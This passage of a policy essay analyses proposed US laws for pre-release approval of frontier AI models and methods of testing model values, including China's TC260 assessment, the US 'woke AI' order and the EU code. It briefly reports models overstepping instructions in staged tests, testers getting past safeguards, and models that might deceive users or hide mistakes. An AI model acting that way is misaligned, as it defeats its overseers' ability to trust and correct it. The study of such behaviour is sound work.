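Hawley and Blumenthal returned in 2025 with a bill that would make testing compulsory. Any developer above 10^26 training operations would have to join a programme at the Department of Energy and hand over its code, training data and weights on request. According to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, developers that did not comply could not deploy a model and would face steep daily fines. But the stated purpose of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) is to give Congress data for future regulation, so a developer that complied might still be free to release a model with alarming test results.

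The American AI Security Act, introduced by Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler on 10 November 2026, comes closer to requiring government approval for release. MeriTalk, a news site on government technology, reports that developers would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA) access to a covered model before its first release and again after substantial modifications. The agency would have 30 days to check whether the model poses serious cyber threats or could help with chemical, biological or radiological weapons, and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model, but could go ahead if the government missed its deadline.

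That last provision protects developers from an agency that never answers, and gives the government a good reason to hire enough testers. But it also makes the most complicated models the most likely to be released unexamined, because they take the longest to examine. A better rule might distinguish between an agency that has done nothing and one that has found a specific danger but needs more time to understand it.

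Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues call it a full licensing regime, with a regulator in the Commerce Department and independent organisations evaluating models. They consider a draft of the SAFE AI Act stronger still, because it would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The draft would also allow limits on the pace of development.

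The SAFE draft therefore falls between requiring approval for releases and giving the government power to block them. Everybody must submit to testing, but the Secretary would apparently have to step in to stop a release. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office, describes this power as "targeted emergency authority" with civil penalties and due process. The emergency power would begin almost immediately, but most other measures would start only after 18 months, more than twice the time between the announcement of Claude Mythos Preview and the Astra models' success on Zero Energy.

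Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, proposes giving independent auditors a role that other proposals give to officials. Under her framework, described in MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*, the auditors would verify that a developer meets federal safeguards before it releases a covered model. If a bad audit stops the release, this could amount to release approval by a private firm.

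Representative Pramila Jayapal has proposed licensing AI companies as well as models. Congress would have to authorise any AI company valued at $1 billion or more, and smaller ones would need a charter from a new authority. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that high-risk systems would also need federal approval before release, that charters would need renewal every ten years, and that the proposal does not define "AI company". Licensing companies makes it easier to control what happens before release, but Congress could refuse to authorise a company for reasons that have little to do with whether a given model is dangerous, such as a quarrel between its owner and the majority party.

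Congress also has to decide how much states may still regulate AI. The FRONTIER Act grew out of a June draft, the Great American AI Act, which would have overridden state rules for three years. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) called that draft the best federal framework for frontier AI safety so far, but judged it harmful overall because of its effect on state laws. The July bill would have overridden the states only on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Representative Lori Trahan's November revision, MONITOR and the SAFE draft would all let stricter state laws stand. Anthropic's October draft would have overridden some of them.

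This makes it easier to pass a modest federal law without weakening California's, but a developer might face several authorities with different standards. That burden is light when the states only require reports. It would be much heavier if several states each required their own approval, since the strictest or slowest state would in practice decide for the whole country.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. Any that have not passed when this Congress ends in January will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, count at least 259 Democrats in the next House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted, so even a united Democratic party would need about 31 House Republicans and 11 Senate Republicans. The SAFE draft has one Republican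 sponsor. Republican Jay Obernolte, who co-wrote the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, had not formally joined her revised version by early December.

### One model under four sets of rules

Suppose a large American developer plans to release a hosted model on 1 March. In tests, the model takes over a simulated company network nearly every time. Its safeguards block most requests for help with such attacks, but testers get past them within a day. Tests for biological and loss-of-control risks find nothing alarming. The table shows what could happen under the current federal rules and three of the proposals.

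| Rules | Who tests | Who can stop it | On what standard | How quickly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal rules now | CAISI and other agencies, if the developer agrees | Nobody under the June order; Commerce may claim an export power | None published | Up to 30 days of access; an export letter takes effect at once |
| Anthropic's October draft | The developer and registered evaluators | A federal judge, at Commerce's request | Foreseeable, near-term risk of over $1 billion in damage, or over 50 deaths or serious injuries | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours; the court then sets the pace |
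| FRONTIER Act, July text | The developer and licensed assessors | The Commerce Secretary | "Imminent catastrophic risk", with similar figures | As soon as the Secretary makes the finding |
| American AI Security Act | The NSA | The government, by requiring the NSA's recommendations | Capabilities that could enable serious cyber threats | 30 days, or 60 with an extension |

Under the present rules, the developer could disregard the government's advice and release the model on 1 March. Officials might then try an export letter, as they did in June. That would be fast, but it would restrict only foreigners' access, and the danger could just as easily come from an American.

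Anthropic's draft would require the government to predict damage from a test result. This would be difficult, and the developer's lawyers would cite a caution like the National Cyber Security Centre's about the Astra results. The government might have strong evidence that the model is good at hacking and still fail to show a near-term risk of more than $1 billion in damage.

The FRONTIER Act uses similar figures but lets the Secretary judge whether the evidence meets them. The Secretary could issue an order on 28 February. The developer could dispute the word "imminent", since the model has harmed nobody and someone would first have to defeat its safeguards. But the power would be of little use if the Secretary waited until an attack was under way.

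The American AI Security Act seems to handle this case best. If the developer submitted the model on 1 January, the NSA would have until 31 January, or 2 March with the extension. The NSA would not need to predict how much damage the model would do. It could recommend stronger filters and reserve exploit writing for vetted users, and the developer could release everything else. But if the NSA had not finished by 2 March, the public would get the model with its weak safeguards, and the government would need some other power to stop the release.

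The good results in biology would make little difference under any of these rules, since one dangerous ability is enough.

### The case for approval

Supporters of requiring approval before release argue that a developer cannot be relied on to wait, because it earns the revenue from its model while other people suffer much of any harm. They add that some of that harm is irreversible, so an authority that can act only after release may act too late.

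Schiff adds that even a careful company may be unable to delay a release. In MeriTalk's *Schiff Rejects AI Industry Self-Policing, Calls for Federal Oversight*, he blames the profit motive and a "collective action problem", in which a company that delays for safety falls behind competitors that don't. A rule that binds every company would remove that disadvantage, at least among companies under the same government.

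Companies sometimes choose to delay a model. On 30 November, less than two weeks after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security. OpenAI held back Astra in the summer. These cases show that the incentive to release is not overwhelming, but they are weaker evidence that companies will delay for as long as the public would want, because the company decides when the danger has passed.

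How much approval adds depends on what the government could still do after release. Let p be the chance that a submitted model is dangerous, q the chance that the review catches it, and H the extra harm avoided by stopping the model before release instead of withdrawing it afterwards. If each review costs society C in delay and expense, approval is worthwhile when

p × q × H > C

As an invented example, suppose one model in 50 is dangerous, the review catches half of these, and each review costs $100 million. The review would be worth its cost only if H, the harm from releasing a dangerous model, were more than $10 billion. Including the cost of rejecting safe models by mistake would raise that figure.

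For a hosted model, the provider can stop further use within hours, so H includes only the harm done before then and lasting damage from copies made through distillation. For open weights, H includes nearly all the harm the model will ever do. The case for requiring approval before release is therefore much stronger for a dangerous open-weight model than for a hosted one with the same abilities. The proposals should make this distinction, but most don't appear to.

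### Objections to approval

The most common complaint is delay. Anthropic updated its model twice between June and the autumn, from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.2. If both updates had counted as substantial modifications, two 60-day reviews could have taken up four months. The company could have kept working during the reviews, but customers and defenders would have used older models for longer. Early access for trusted partners, which the June order already provides for, would reduce the delay for defenders.

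A fixed deadline limits delay, but the agency may still rush its tests. Some of the best evidence takes months to produce, as the biology trial showed, so an agency with 60 days will rely mostly on automated tests. Its approval will then carry more authority than the evidence justifies. Customers may think approval means a model is safe, when the NSA has only failed to find certain dangers in the time available.

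Large firms might also shape the rules to suit themselves. They can afford lawyers and repeated tests that new competitors often can't. A bill in the previous U.S. Congress began with the principle that new requirements should not bar new entrants. High thresholds are a reasonable answer for now. Anthropic's framework would cover only developers of very large models whose yearly AI revenue exceeds $500 million or whose yearly research spending exceeds $1 billion, so a start-up would not have to ask permission. But because money is a poor measure of risk, a dangerous model that was cheap to develop might then escape review.

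Anthropic's October draft shows how capture might begin, since a company that would be subject to the law wrote a text that made it difficult to block its own models. The episode is also some evidence that capture can fail, because a newspaper published the draft, safety advocates objected, and the company promised changes within days. Companies are less likely to meet such resistance over technical standards, which few outsiders read.

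Trump has argued the opposite of the capture theory. In September he asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that would drive them into "oblivion and bankruptcy". The chief executives may sincerely want regulation and still prefer rules that their competitors would find harder to meet.

Political misuse worries people who otherwise want strong rules. An administration that can withhold approval could punish a company for its politics or demand favours in return for a release. Both the FRONTIER Act and the SAFE draft would give the blocking power to the Commerce Secretary, whose department sent Anthropic the unexplained letter in June. Lau and colleagues also report that Trump and his vice president pressed Nvidia's directors in November to reinstate the company's chief executive. A president who does that might also be tempted to intervene in a release decision.

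Officials could misuse this power even if Congress passes no law, because the June directive needed no new law. A statute could restrain them by making them give reasons, meet a published standard and defend their decision in court. Anthropic's draft gives the best protection against misuse, and the FRONTIER Act allows the fastest response. Congress could combine the two by letting the Secretary stop a model for perhaps two weeks and requiring a judge's approval for any longer suspension. Under such a rule, the government would have had to justify the June directive within three weeks.

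The government may also lack the expertise to decide, given CAISI's small budget. Gottheimer argues that outside testing organisations cannot replace government reviews because they lack the capacity and security clearances, but MONITOR and the FRONTIER Act would still rely on them. Nat Purser of the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which supports mandatory audits, told AP that models are becoming harder to oversee as they grow more powerful. An authority could therefore approve dangerous models because it cannot find the danger, or refuse harmless ones because nobody can prove them safe. The law should specify which of these mistakes officials ought to prefer for each kind of model.

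In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024) examined disclosure, registration, licensing and auditing, and found that proposals often fail to achieve their own aims. Some proposed rules do not match the harm they are meant to prevent. Others pursue conflicting values, such as safety and open competition. Guha and colleagues also asked whether a rule is technically possible and whether any institution could carry it out.

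An approval rule that applied only on release day would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, which happened during testing. The SAFE draft avoids this problem by covering internal deployment, and the FRONTIER Act does so by letting the Secretary suspend internal use. But if testing itself can cause the accident, even a rule on internal deployment may apply too late, and officials would need some power over how developers run dangerous tests.

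The conflict between secrecy and outside scrutiny is harder to remove. Secrecy lets an NSA review draw on classified knowledge of real attackers, but it also keeps outsiders from checking the reasoning behind the review. Publishing everything except the test tasks would only partly solve this.

Guha and colleagues also point out that reforms outside AI law may sometimes address a harm better. For the imaginary hacking model, requiring hospitals and power companies to fix known security flaws promptly would help against every attacker, including those using foreign or open models that no American authority could have blocked. It would not help against flaws that nobody has found yet, and it would cost hospitals money they may not have. But unlike a refusal to approve one company's model, it would still be useful after a competitor released an equally capable model.

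## What it means to test a system's values

Most of the bills before Congress would have someone judge what a model can do. An authority could also use a value test, which checks whether a model's answers and actions fit a stated set of values. China already expects companies to run value tests on many public AI services, and the US government asks for something much looser from companies that sell it AI models.

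In *Four Settings and a Proposal*, Noriega and Plaza borrow a definition from psychology, in which values are beliefs about desirable goals that people apply across many situations, use to judge actions, and rank against each other. Nobody can directly observe a model's beliefs, if it has any, so Noriega and Plaza ask only for an observable way to determine how far a system fits an explicit list of values. A value test in this sense compares the model's behaviour with a list that somebody wrote, without having to settle whether the model cares about anything.

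### How a value test differs from a capability test

A value test measures what a model does when it has a choice, so testers should keep the model as close as possible to the version people will use. This differs from a capability test, in which testers try to get the model's best performance, often with its safeguards removed.

A single success is enough to show that a model can take over a simulated network, but a single honest answer shows very little about whether a model tends to be honest, because it may answer differently the next time. Someone also has to decide what counts as a good answer to a question about abortion, whereas whether the model took over the network is a matter of fact.

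A system can have the ability to cause harm without showing the inclination, or the reverse. GPT-6 Astra could take over UK AISI's hardest simulated network but never overstepped in OpenAI's test. GPT-5.6 Sol often overstepped in that test but could not take over the network. Astra did overstep in UK AISI's supply-chain simulation, so an inclination that is absent in one situation may still appear in another.

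American and Chinese tests can both give a government an early look at a model. Carvao (2026), in *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, sees the same institutional pattern in CAISI's testing agreements and China's assessments, but points out that the American tests concern national security and hacking, while China's are tied to the control of information. A model too weak to hurt anyone would worry CAISI very little, but it could still fail in China because of what it said about the government.

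### Four standards and one question

A value test needs a standard, and there are at least four kinds. One is the rules of conduct that some developers publish for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution. A tester could instead use legal rights, such as privacy and freedom from discrimination. A government might prefer its official doctrine. Or the tester could survey a population and check whether the model's opinions resemble the public's.

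Suppose a user asks a model whether Taiwan should become formally independent. The model replies that Taiwan governs itself, that Beijing claims it as part of China, and that people in Taiwan disagree about what to do. It gives the main arguments for and against independence and declines to choose between them.

| Standard | Result | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A developer's rule requiring balance on political questions | Pass | The answer gives both sides and endorses neither |
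| Rights to privacy and freedom from discrimination | Pass | The answer infringes nobody's rights |
| Official doctrine in China | Probably fail | Arguments for independence may count as inciting separatism or undermining national unity |
| Measured opinions of a population | Depends on the population | If most people surveyed favour one side, a neutral answer does not match their view |

The developer could fix the Chinese result by having the model call Taiwan an inseparable part of China and omit the other side, but that answer would break the rule requiring balance. No wording can satisfy both standards. A report that a model "passed a values test" therefore means almost nothing unless it names the standard.

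A survey standard also demands much more of a model than rights do, since it gives the model a target to match on every question in the survey. Rights rule out only some answers, so a model could argue for either side of the Taiwan question without infringing anyone's privacy.

### How testers look for values

The cheapest method is a questionnaire. Testers give the model multiple-choice questions, perhaps from an existing opinion survey, and repeat them with the options in a different order to see which options it picks and how consistently. They infer that the choices reflect a lasting leaning that would also appear when a user asks for help with a speech or a school essay. Questionnaires make it easy to compare a model with people, but people rarely give chatbots surveys in ordinary use.

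Testers can get closer to ordinary use by asking open questions on sensitive subjects and having people, or another model, rate the answers. In one version, testers use paired prompts, such as asking for the best case for raising a tax and then the best case for cutting it, and compare the two essays for length, quality and caveats. If the system treats the two sides of the tax question unequally, testers can reasonably infer political bias. The same inference would be wrong for a pair about whether the Earth is flat, because a system should not treat those two positions equally. The ratings also depend on the raters' own political opinions.

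A refusal test counts how often the model declines to answer. It needs one set of questions that the model should refuse and another that it should answer, because a model that refused everything would score perfectly if tested only on the first set. Refusals are easy to count, but the count doesn't show why the model refused. The model may have recognised a harmful request, reacted to a single word, or misunderstood the question.

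The most demanding method is a staged task. Testers give the model a goal, some tools, and an opportunity to deceive someone or exceed its instructions, then read the record of what it did. OpenAI and UK AISI both tested Astra this way. This method lets testers observe the model's actions, which are closer than its opinions to what people fear from an autonomous system. Testers still have to infer why the model acted as it did and whether it would do the same outside the simulation. They also have to build a believable scene and read long records, so they can cover far fewer situations than with a questionnaire.

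Questionnaires, ratings and refusal counts all assess what a system says. That may be adequate for a chatbot that only talks, but it is a poor way to assess an agent with access to a company's network, since the agent could answer every question about honesty correctly and still hide its mistakes from its user.

### China's assessment of public AI services

China has the most developed official value test. In April 2023 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, proposed requiring every provider to apply for a security assessment before offering generative AI to the public. The final rules require an assessment only for services "with public opinion attributes or social mobilization capabilities" (Library of Congress, 2023). This vague phrase could plausibly cover any popular chatbot that discusses the news.

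Those final rules, the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), took effect on 15 August 2023. Article 4 requires services to "uphold the Core Socialist Values", an official list of twelve that includes prosperity, democracy, harmony and patriotism. Article 17 requires the security assessment and a filing on the provider's algorithms. The measures exempt organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public, so, unlike some of the American bills, they do not cover internal deployment.

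The procedure for testing a chatbot for harmony comes from a separate document, *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), known as TC260-003. TC260, the national standards committee for cybersecurity, published it in February 2024. A national standard with the same title followed, the State Administration for Market Regulation and Standardization Administration of China's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025). It is usually called GB/T 45654-2025 and took effect on 1 November 2025. Some of the companies taking the test helped to draft this national standard, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Huawei's cloud company.

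Both documents list 31 risks in five groups:

- *Violations of core socialist values* (8 risks), including inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, ethnic hatred, obscenity, and false and harmful information.
- *Discrimination* (9), by ethnicity, belief, nationality, region, gender, age, occupation, health, or in other ways.
- *Commercial violations* (5), such as infringing copyright or disclosing trade secrets.
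- *Violations of other people's rights* (7), such as defamation and breaches of privacy.
- *Failure to meet the needs of sensitive services* (2), meaning inaccurate or useless answers in fields such as medicine and finance.

Many of these would be uncontroversial in most countries. The first group is the distinctive one. In it, the drafters made a broad doctrine testable by replacing its twelve values with eight kinds of forbidden content. Testers only have to decide whether an answer contains something on the list, not whether it promotes harmony or friendship. A model that passes has avoided certain statements, which is much less than upholding a set of values.

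To run the assessment, a company builds three banks of questions and tests the model on a random sample from each.

| Question bank | Minimum size | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions that could draw out any of the 31 risks | 2,000 | 1,000 | At least 90% of answers contain none of the risks |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | At least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | No more than 5% refused |

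People check one sample of at least 1,000 answers from the large bank, and software checks another. Both check the model's unprocessed output, so a company can't rely on a filter to clean up the answers. The company should update the banks at least once a month.

In 2024, TC260 made the pass marks compulsory but only recommended the size of the question banks. The 2025 standard includes the 90% pass mark in its main requirements, but lists the bank sizes and refusal rates in an appendix labelled "for reference".

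The bank of questions that the model should answer has to cover China's political system, beliefs, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects. A company therefore can't pass by training its model to change the subject whenever politics comes up. The model has to say something about Chinese history while avoiding the forbidden content, so the rules influence what models say as well as what they refuse to discuss.

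A model could reach the 90% pass mark while failing every question on some political risks. The standard requires only 50 questions on each of the eight political risks in the large bank, or 2.5% of a bank of 2,000. If a sample of 1,000 had the same proportions, it would contain 25 questions on separatism. A model that got all 25 wrong and everything else right would score 97.5%, and one that failed every question on four of the eight political risks could still score exactly 90%. The refusal test allows 15 errors in 300 questions, and a single risk might account for only 12 of the questions, so a model could fail all of those and still pass. A separate pass mark for each risk would solve this. The standard doesn't set one, though the regulator may look at individual risks more closely in practice.

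The company's freedom to write the questions matters more than luck in drawing the sample. A score near 90% on 1,000 questions is accurate to within about two percentage points, but it measures only performance on that company's own question bank. The minimums for each risk add up to 1,130 questions, so the company chooses the subjects of the other 870. If the model answered all of those correctly, it would need to get only about 82% of the rest right to score 90% overall.

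Under TC260-003, the company can assess itself or hire an outside firm. It marks each provision "conforms", "does not conform" or "not applicable", attaches evidence, and submits the report when it files with the regulator. An in-house report must be signed by the company's legal representative, the person responsible for the safety assessment, and the person responsible for its legal part. One person may sign in two of these roles. Requiring signatures is a sensible way to discourage careless testing, because the regulator can hold the signers responsible.

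It is less clear how close this comes to release approval. The Library of Congress says Article 17 requires providers to apply to the regulator for an assessment, but in another English translation providers carry out the assessment themselves. TC260-003 fits the second reading better. A company that falls short on some provisions must explain why it did and how it will comply, and TC260 does not state that a partial failure prevents it from filing. The regulator can still order a provider to suspend its service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious.

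The same list of risks also affects how companies train models, long before the final test. A company may not train on a data source if more than 5% of a sample from it contains "illegal and unhealthy information", which mostly means the first four groups of risks. It must also filter the data it does collect. The 2025 standard suggests using a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then testing it again. This is a practical way to change a model's answers, but it makes the final score less informative if the company trains and tests the model on similar questions.

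Chinese chatbots behave roughly as one would expect under these rules. DeepSeek's, for example, became known in early 2025 for refusing to discuss the 1989 crackdown around Tiananmen Square. It is hard to tell how much of this is due to the assessment, because Chinese companies also have to obey older censorship laws and train their models partly on a censored internet. Comparing the same model before and after its developer prepared it for filing would give better evidence, but outsiders rarely have both versions. CSET, the Georgetown University research centre that published the English translation of the 2025 standard, considers it unclear how far the authorities can enforce the stricter measures when Chinese companies compete so fiercely and release models so quickly.

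The assessment also has a large gap in its coverage of autonomous systems. In 2024, TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive humans or copy itself. Yet the assessment's 31 risks mostly concern the content of training data and answers, and its question banks include no staged task in which a model could deceive anyone. A model might pass the assessment and still deceive its user about whether it had finished a job.

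### The US order on ideological neutrality

The United States has no value test for models sold to the public, but it has set values for the models that federal agencies buy. President Trump signed Executive Order 14319, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), on 23 July. The order criticizes models that put "diversity, equity, and inclusion" ahead of accuracy, and cites one that produced images of the Founding Fathers, the Pope and Vikings with the wrong race or sex.

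The order allows agencies to buy only large language models built according to two principles. "Truth-seeking" means answering factual questions truthfully, prioritising historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and admitting uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" means being a nonpartisan tool that does not manipulate its answers in favour of dogmas "such as DEI". Developers may not intentionally build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them.

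That exception turns part of the neutrality principle into a disclosure rule. A vendor can meet the requirement to disclose its ideological judgments by publishing the model's system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before a conversation), its specifications or its test results. A model with a disclosed political slant might then be acceptable, though it could still break the rule against manipulating answers. The word "intentionally" also limits the principle. A model might lean to one side only because of its training text, and a test could detect the lean but not whether anyone intended it.

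The two principles can also conflict. The order lists systemic racism among the concepts it counts as DEI. Suppose a federal economist asks a model to summarise research on the wealth gap between Black and white Americans. Some of that research uses the concept, so an accurate summary would have to mention it, but a reader who had the order's opening in mind might call that summary ideological. The sensible reading is that a model may report a concept without endorsing it, but the order doesn't define the difference between reporting and endorsing, and agencies need a definition before they can score an answer.

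The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025), the guidance that the order called for, does not supply a test either. It tells agencies to request at least four things from a vendor:

1. a policy on acceptable use;
2. a model, system or data card, which is a summary of how the developer trained and tested the product;
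3. guides for users;
4. a way for users to report answers that break the principles.

An agency that wants more assurance may ask for the results of the vendor's own bias tests, such as paired prompts on political topics, though the guidance sets no pass mark. It may also ask which outputs the vendor's filters block and whether the vendor changed the model to comply with another government's rules.

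The consequences of a violation are more definite. Agencies should make the requirements a condition of eligibility and payment, so they can end the contract if a vendor refuses to correct a violation. Under the order, that vendor would also have to pay to remove the model. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing rules. They should change existing contracts where practicable, and before extending them at the latest. National security systems are exempt, though the budget office encourages agencies to apply the principles there too. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the office renews it.

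Enforcement was weak as of spring 2026. *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (Hickok, 2026) describes a complaint from civil society groups that Grok, the model from Elon Musk's xAI, was neither objective nor neutral. The groups cited answers about a "white genocide" in South Africa and others that appeared to doubt the number of people killed in the Holocaust. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, had told a Senate subcommittee that the repercussions for selling the government an untruthful model were "pretty harsh". Hickok reports that, as of 25 March, the administration had taken no action over Grok and was expanding its use, including on a Defense Department platform available to more than three million people.

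Hickok's organisation joined the complaint, so she is not neutral. Part of the military's use might also fall under the exemption for national security. But her criticism of the procedure doesn't depend on whether she is right about Grok. Vendors choose their own tests, report their own results and usually receive the complaints about bad answers. If one agency reads a vendor's documents strictly and another accepts a general description, the same model could satisfy one and not the other.

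The Chinese and American rules both leave most of the testing to companies. China sets the number of test questions and the passing scores, while the United States asks companies for documents. The American approach is less burdensome and leaves more room for different views of neutrality, but it makes violations harder to prove because it sets no passing score.

### The wording in the EU code

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose models takes a third approach. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the AI Act, and its safety chapter applies to the most capable models. Companies that sign that chapter agree to look for sources of serious risk, including a model's propensities. The code lists "misalignment with human values" as one of these propensities, with disregard for fundamental rights as the example. It lists misalignment with human intent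 and discriminatory bias separately.

Separating intent from values is useful. A model that helps its user stalk someone is following the user's intent but disregarding the victim's right to privacy. A model that exceeds its instructions to protect that victim would instead be disregarding its user's intent.

The code does not list the human values it covers or set a pass mark. The example suggests that legal rights are the safest place to start, since Europe has written them down in its Charter of Fundamental Rights and its courts interpret them. But "human values" is broader than "fundamental rights", and the code leaves companies to decide what else to include. Companies must treat a mismatch between a model and these values as a possible source of serious risk, but they do not have to prove that the model shares Europe's values. The European Commission has enforcement powers under the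 act, but it would have very little specific wording to enforce on this point.

### The argument for testing values

The case for value testing becomes stronger as models become more capable. If a model can't break into a well-defended network, its inclinations hardly matter to the people who run the network. Once it can, they also need to know what it does when nobody has told it to attack, which a capability test does not measure. Supporters therefore want an authority to test a model's values before release and to hold back models that fail. Their argument needs four premises:

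1. Society's values can be stated precisely enough to test.
2. The authority that sets the test is legitimate.
3. A test can measure whether a system acts on those values.
4. Behaviour under test carries over to use.

The first premise is about translating values into specific criteria. Noriega and Plaza show how this might work for a system that coordinates city traffic. The people concerned agree on a label, such as "safety", and then on what it means in that setting, such as the number and severity of accidents. Engineers turn those into measures and targets. The Chinese drafters similarly turned core socialist values into eight kinds of forbidden content. But a general-purpose model doesn't have a traffic system's single purpose and known set of users, and it may have to apply "safety" to both a medical question and a computer program.

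The second premise is needed because a precise standard can still be wrong, or be imposed by someone with no right to do so. The authority needs more legitimacy when failing the test has greater consequences. A government that refuses to buy a model for its own offices is acting as a customer and can follow its own preferences. But if it keeps the model from everyone, it is deciding which answers a whole population may receive, and it needs a much stronger claim to speak for that population.

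The third premise connects the list of values to the method. For honesty, a questionnaire can show that the model chooses the honest option, while a staged task can show whether it admits a mistake when hiding it would earn a better score. The premise is easier to defend for narrow values with visible violations, such as not disclosing personal data, than for broad ones such as fairness.

The fourth premise is a prediction that the model will behave after release as it did in testing. Testers see a few thousand answers or a few hundred staged tasks, but millions of people may use the model once it is released, including for purposes the testers did not anticipate. If the model behaves well only in situations that resemble the test, passing the test gives those people little protection.

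An authority needs all four premises to treat a pass as a good reason for release, but it can learn something from a failure with fewer of them. Suppose a model lies to its user in a staged task to hide a mistake. The testers don't need a complete theory of society's values to object, because almost nobody wants a product that does this. They also don't have to show that the model would lie as often in ordinary use, only that the test was realistic enough for the lie to be a warning. It is therefore easier to justify using value tests to find particular kinds of bad behaviour than using them to certify that a model's values are good.

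## Whose values the test should use

Testing whether a model follows "society's values" is much harder to justify than testing whether it lies to hide its mistakes, because people disagree about what those values are and who should decide them.

### Disagreement that argument does not remove

Gabriel (2020) argues in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* that even if philosophers eventually found the correct moral theory, perhaps with help from AI, having testers use it would not be enough. He draws on the philosopher John Rawls's idea of "reasonable pluralism", that people hold reasonable but conflicting beliefs about how to live. Even an authority that had found the truth probably couldn't persuade everyone by evidence and argument, so it would be imposing its values on people who did not share them. Gabriel thinks this could become a form of domination when the technology is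 powerful. He would instead look for principles that people with different beliefs can all accept as fair.

People often agree on the name of a principle but not on what it means. Gabriel cites a review of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines. The guidelines converged on five principles, including fairness and privacy, but differed on what those principles meant. Companies wrote the largest share of the guidelines, and regions such as Africa and Central Asia had little part in them.

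*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) found a similar pattern in 1,500 open-ended answers from people in 75 countries. Truthfulness was the only value that more than a quarter of them asked for, at 49%. Some of them wanted claims with sources, some wanted expert opinion, and some wanted unpopular views. A model asked about a fringe medical theory could not easily satisfy all three. The 49% probably understates how many people care about truth, since people answering an open question mention only what comes to mind. But the conflicting definitions are a problem for anyone who has to mark a model's answers.

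Test designers also have to decide what a model should do when people are evenly divided. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026) compared the advice models gave in two-option situations with the choices people made, and found large gaps where people disagreed most. When people split evenly, a model can match that split only by recommending each option half the time, which means giving opposite advice to users with the same problem. The paper leaves open whether this is better than always recommending the same option.

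LaCroix and Luccioni (2025), in *Metaethical Perspectives on "Benchmarking" AI Ethics*, go further and argue that benchmarking ethics is impossible. A benchmark compares a model's answers with correct ones. Some researchers have proposed taking the correct answers from people's responses to moral dilemmas, such as those in the Moral Machine, an online game that asked whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable crash. But philosophers use such dilemmas to expose conflicts between moral theories, so the dilemmas have no agreed right answer. The average response shows what people say they prefer, which may not be what the car ought to do. If there are no moral facts, as some philosophers believe, the benchmark has nothing to measure. Even if there are, no set of questions could cover all the rare situations a model will meet.

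This is a good argument against a company that advertises its model as "more ethical" because of a high score. It is much weaker against a test that names its standard. Most American states require new lawyers to pass an exam on professional conduct, which tests whether they know the profession's rules and doesn't depend on whether morality is objective. LaCroix and Luccioni leave room for a similar test, since they want researchers to talk about values instead of ethics and specify whose values they mean. Their point about rare situations also applies to driving tests, and is a reason not to treat a pass as a guarantee.

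### Why a vote may not produce a standard

If people disagree, the authority could let them vote. This works well with two options, but with three or more, majorities can contradict each other. Suppose a user asks a model how to fast for ten days. The model could answer in full (A), answer with warnings (B), or refuse (C). Three groups of equal size rank these options:

- The first group wants as much information as possible, so it ranks A over B over C.
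- The second wants warnings and would rather have a refusal than an answer without them, so it ranks B over C over A.
- The third wants a refusal, but thinks that a model that does answer should spare people the lecture, so it ranks C over A over B.

| Vote | Groups in the majority | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | First and third | A |
| B against C | First and second | B |
| C against A | Second and third | C |

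If two thirds of people prefer answer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A, there is no collective ranking to test the model against. Whichever answer the authority marks as correct, two thirds of people would prefer a particular alternative.

Officials could get a result by holding two votes in a row, but the result would depend on which pair was voted on first. If A faces B first and the winner faces C, C wins. If B faces C first, A wins, and if C faces A first, B wins. An official who knew what each group wanted could therefore choose the winner by setting the order of the votes.

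The Marquis de Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century. The economist Kenneth Arrow later proved, more generally, that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can always produce a consistent collective ranking while meeting a few mild conditions. For example, no single person can dictate the result, and the collective ranking of A against B must depend only on how people rank those two.

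These results show only that cycles are possible. If people ranked three options at random, a large electorate would produce a cycle about 9% of the time, and real opinions are usually more orderly. Legislatures face the same difficulty and still pass laws. So a vote can produce a decision that people accept as fair, but the authority shouldn't present that decision as a measurement of what society values. A model that fails the test has broken a rule set by some procedure, and the case for enforcing the rule depends on how good that procedure was.

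### The power to certify opinions

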